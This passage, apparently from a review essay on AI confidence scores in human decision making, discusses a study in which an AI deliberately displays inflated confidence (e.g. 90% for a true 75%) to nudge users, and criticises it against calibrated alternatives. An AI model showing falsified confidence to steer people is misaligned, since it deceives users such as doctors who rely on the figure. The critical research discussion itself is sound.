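A developer who shows 90% while knowing the real figure is 75% gives the person a false belief to change their behavior. Vodrahalli and colleagues concede that their AI "can mislead the user" and say they do not propose the method for practical use. They defend the altered score as a nudge for people who have trouble understanding what a 70% probability means.

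That defense is weakest when the person needs the number for something else. A doctor may have to tell a patient how likely a diagnosis is, or weigh a small risk of a serious disease against the side effects of treatment. An exaggerated score would distort both. A multicalibrated score still matches how often the outcome occurs, so the doctor can use it for both purposes as long as they know that it includes their own opinion.

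*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* recommends keeping the calibrated probability available and disclosing any altered version. But disclosure could defeat the purpose of exaggeration, because people who know the scores are too high may follow the AI less, as in the second city-photograph experiment. Vodrahalli and colleagues did not test whether exaggerated scores still help people who know they are exaggerated.

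*Who Should I Trust* (2023) suggests that the system compare how likely the person and the AI each are to be right, because people judge their own chances poorly. The system then adapts the interface or the order of steps to the result. This does not require a false score, but it does need a good estimate of the person's accuracy on each case.
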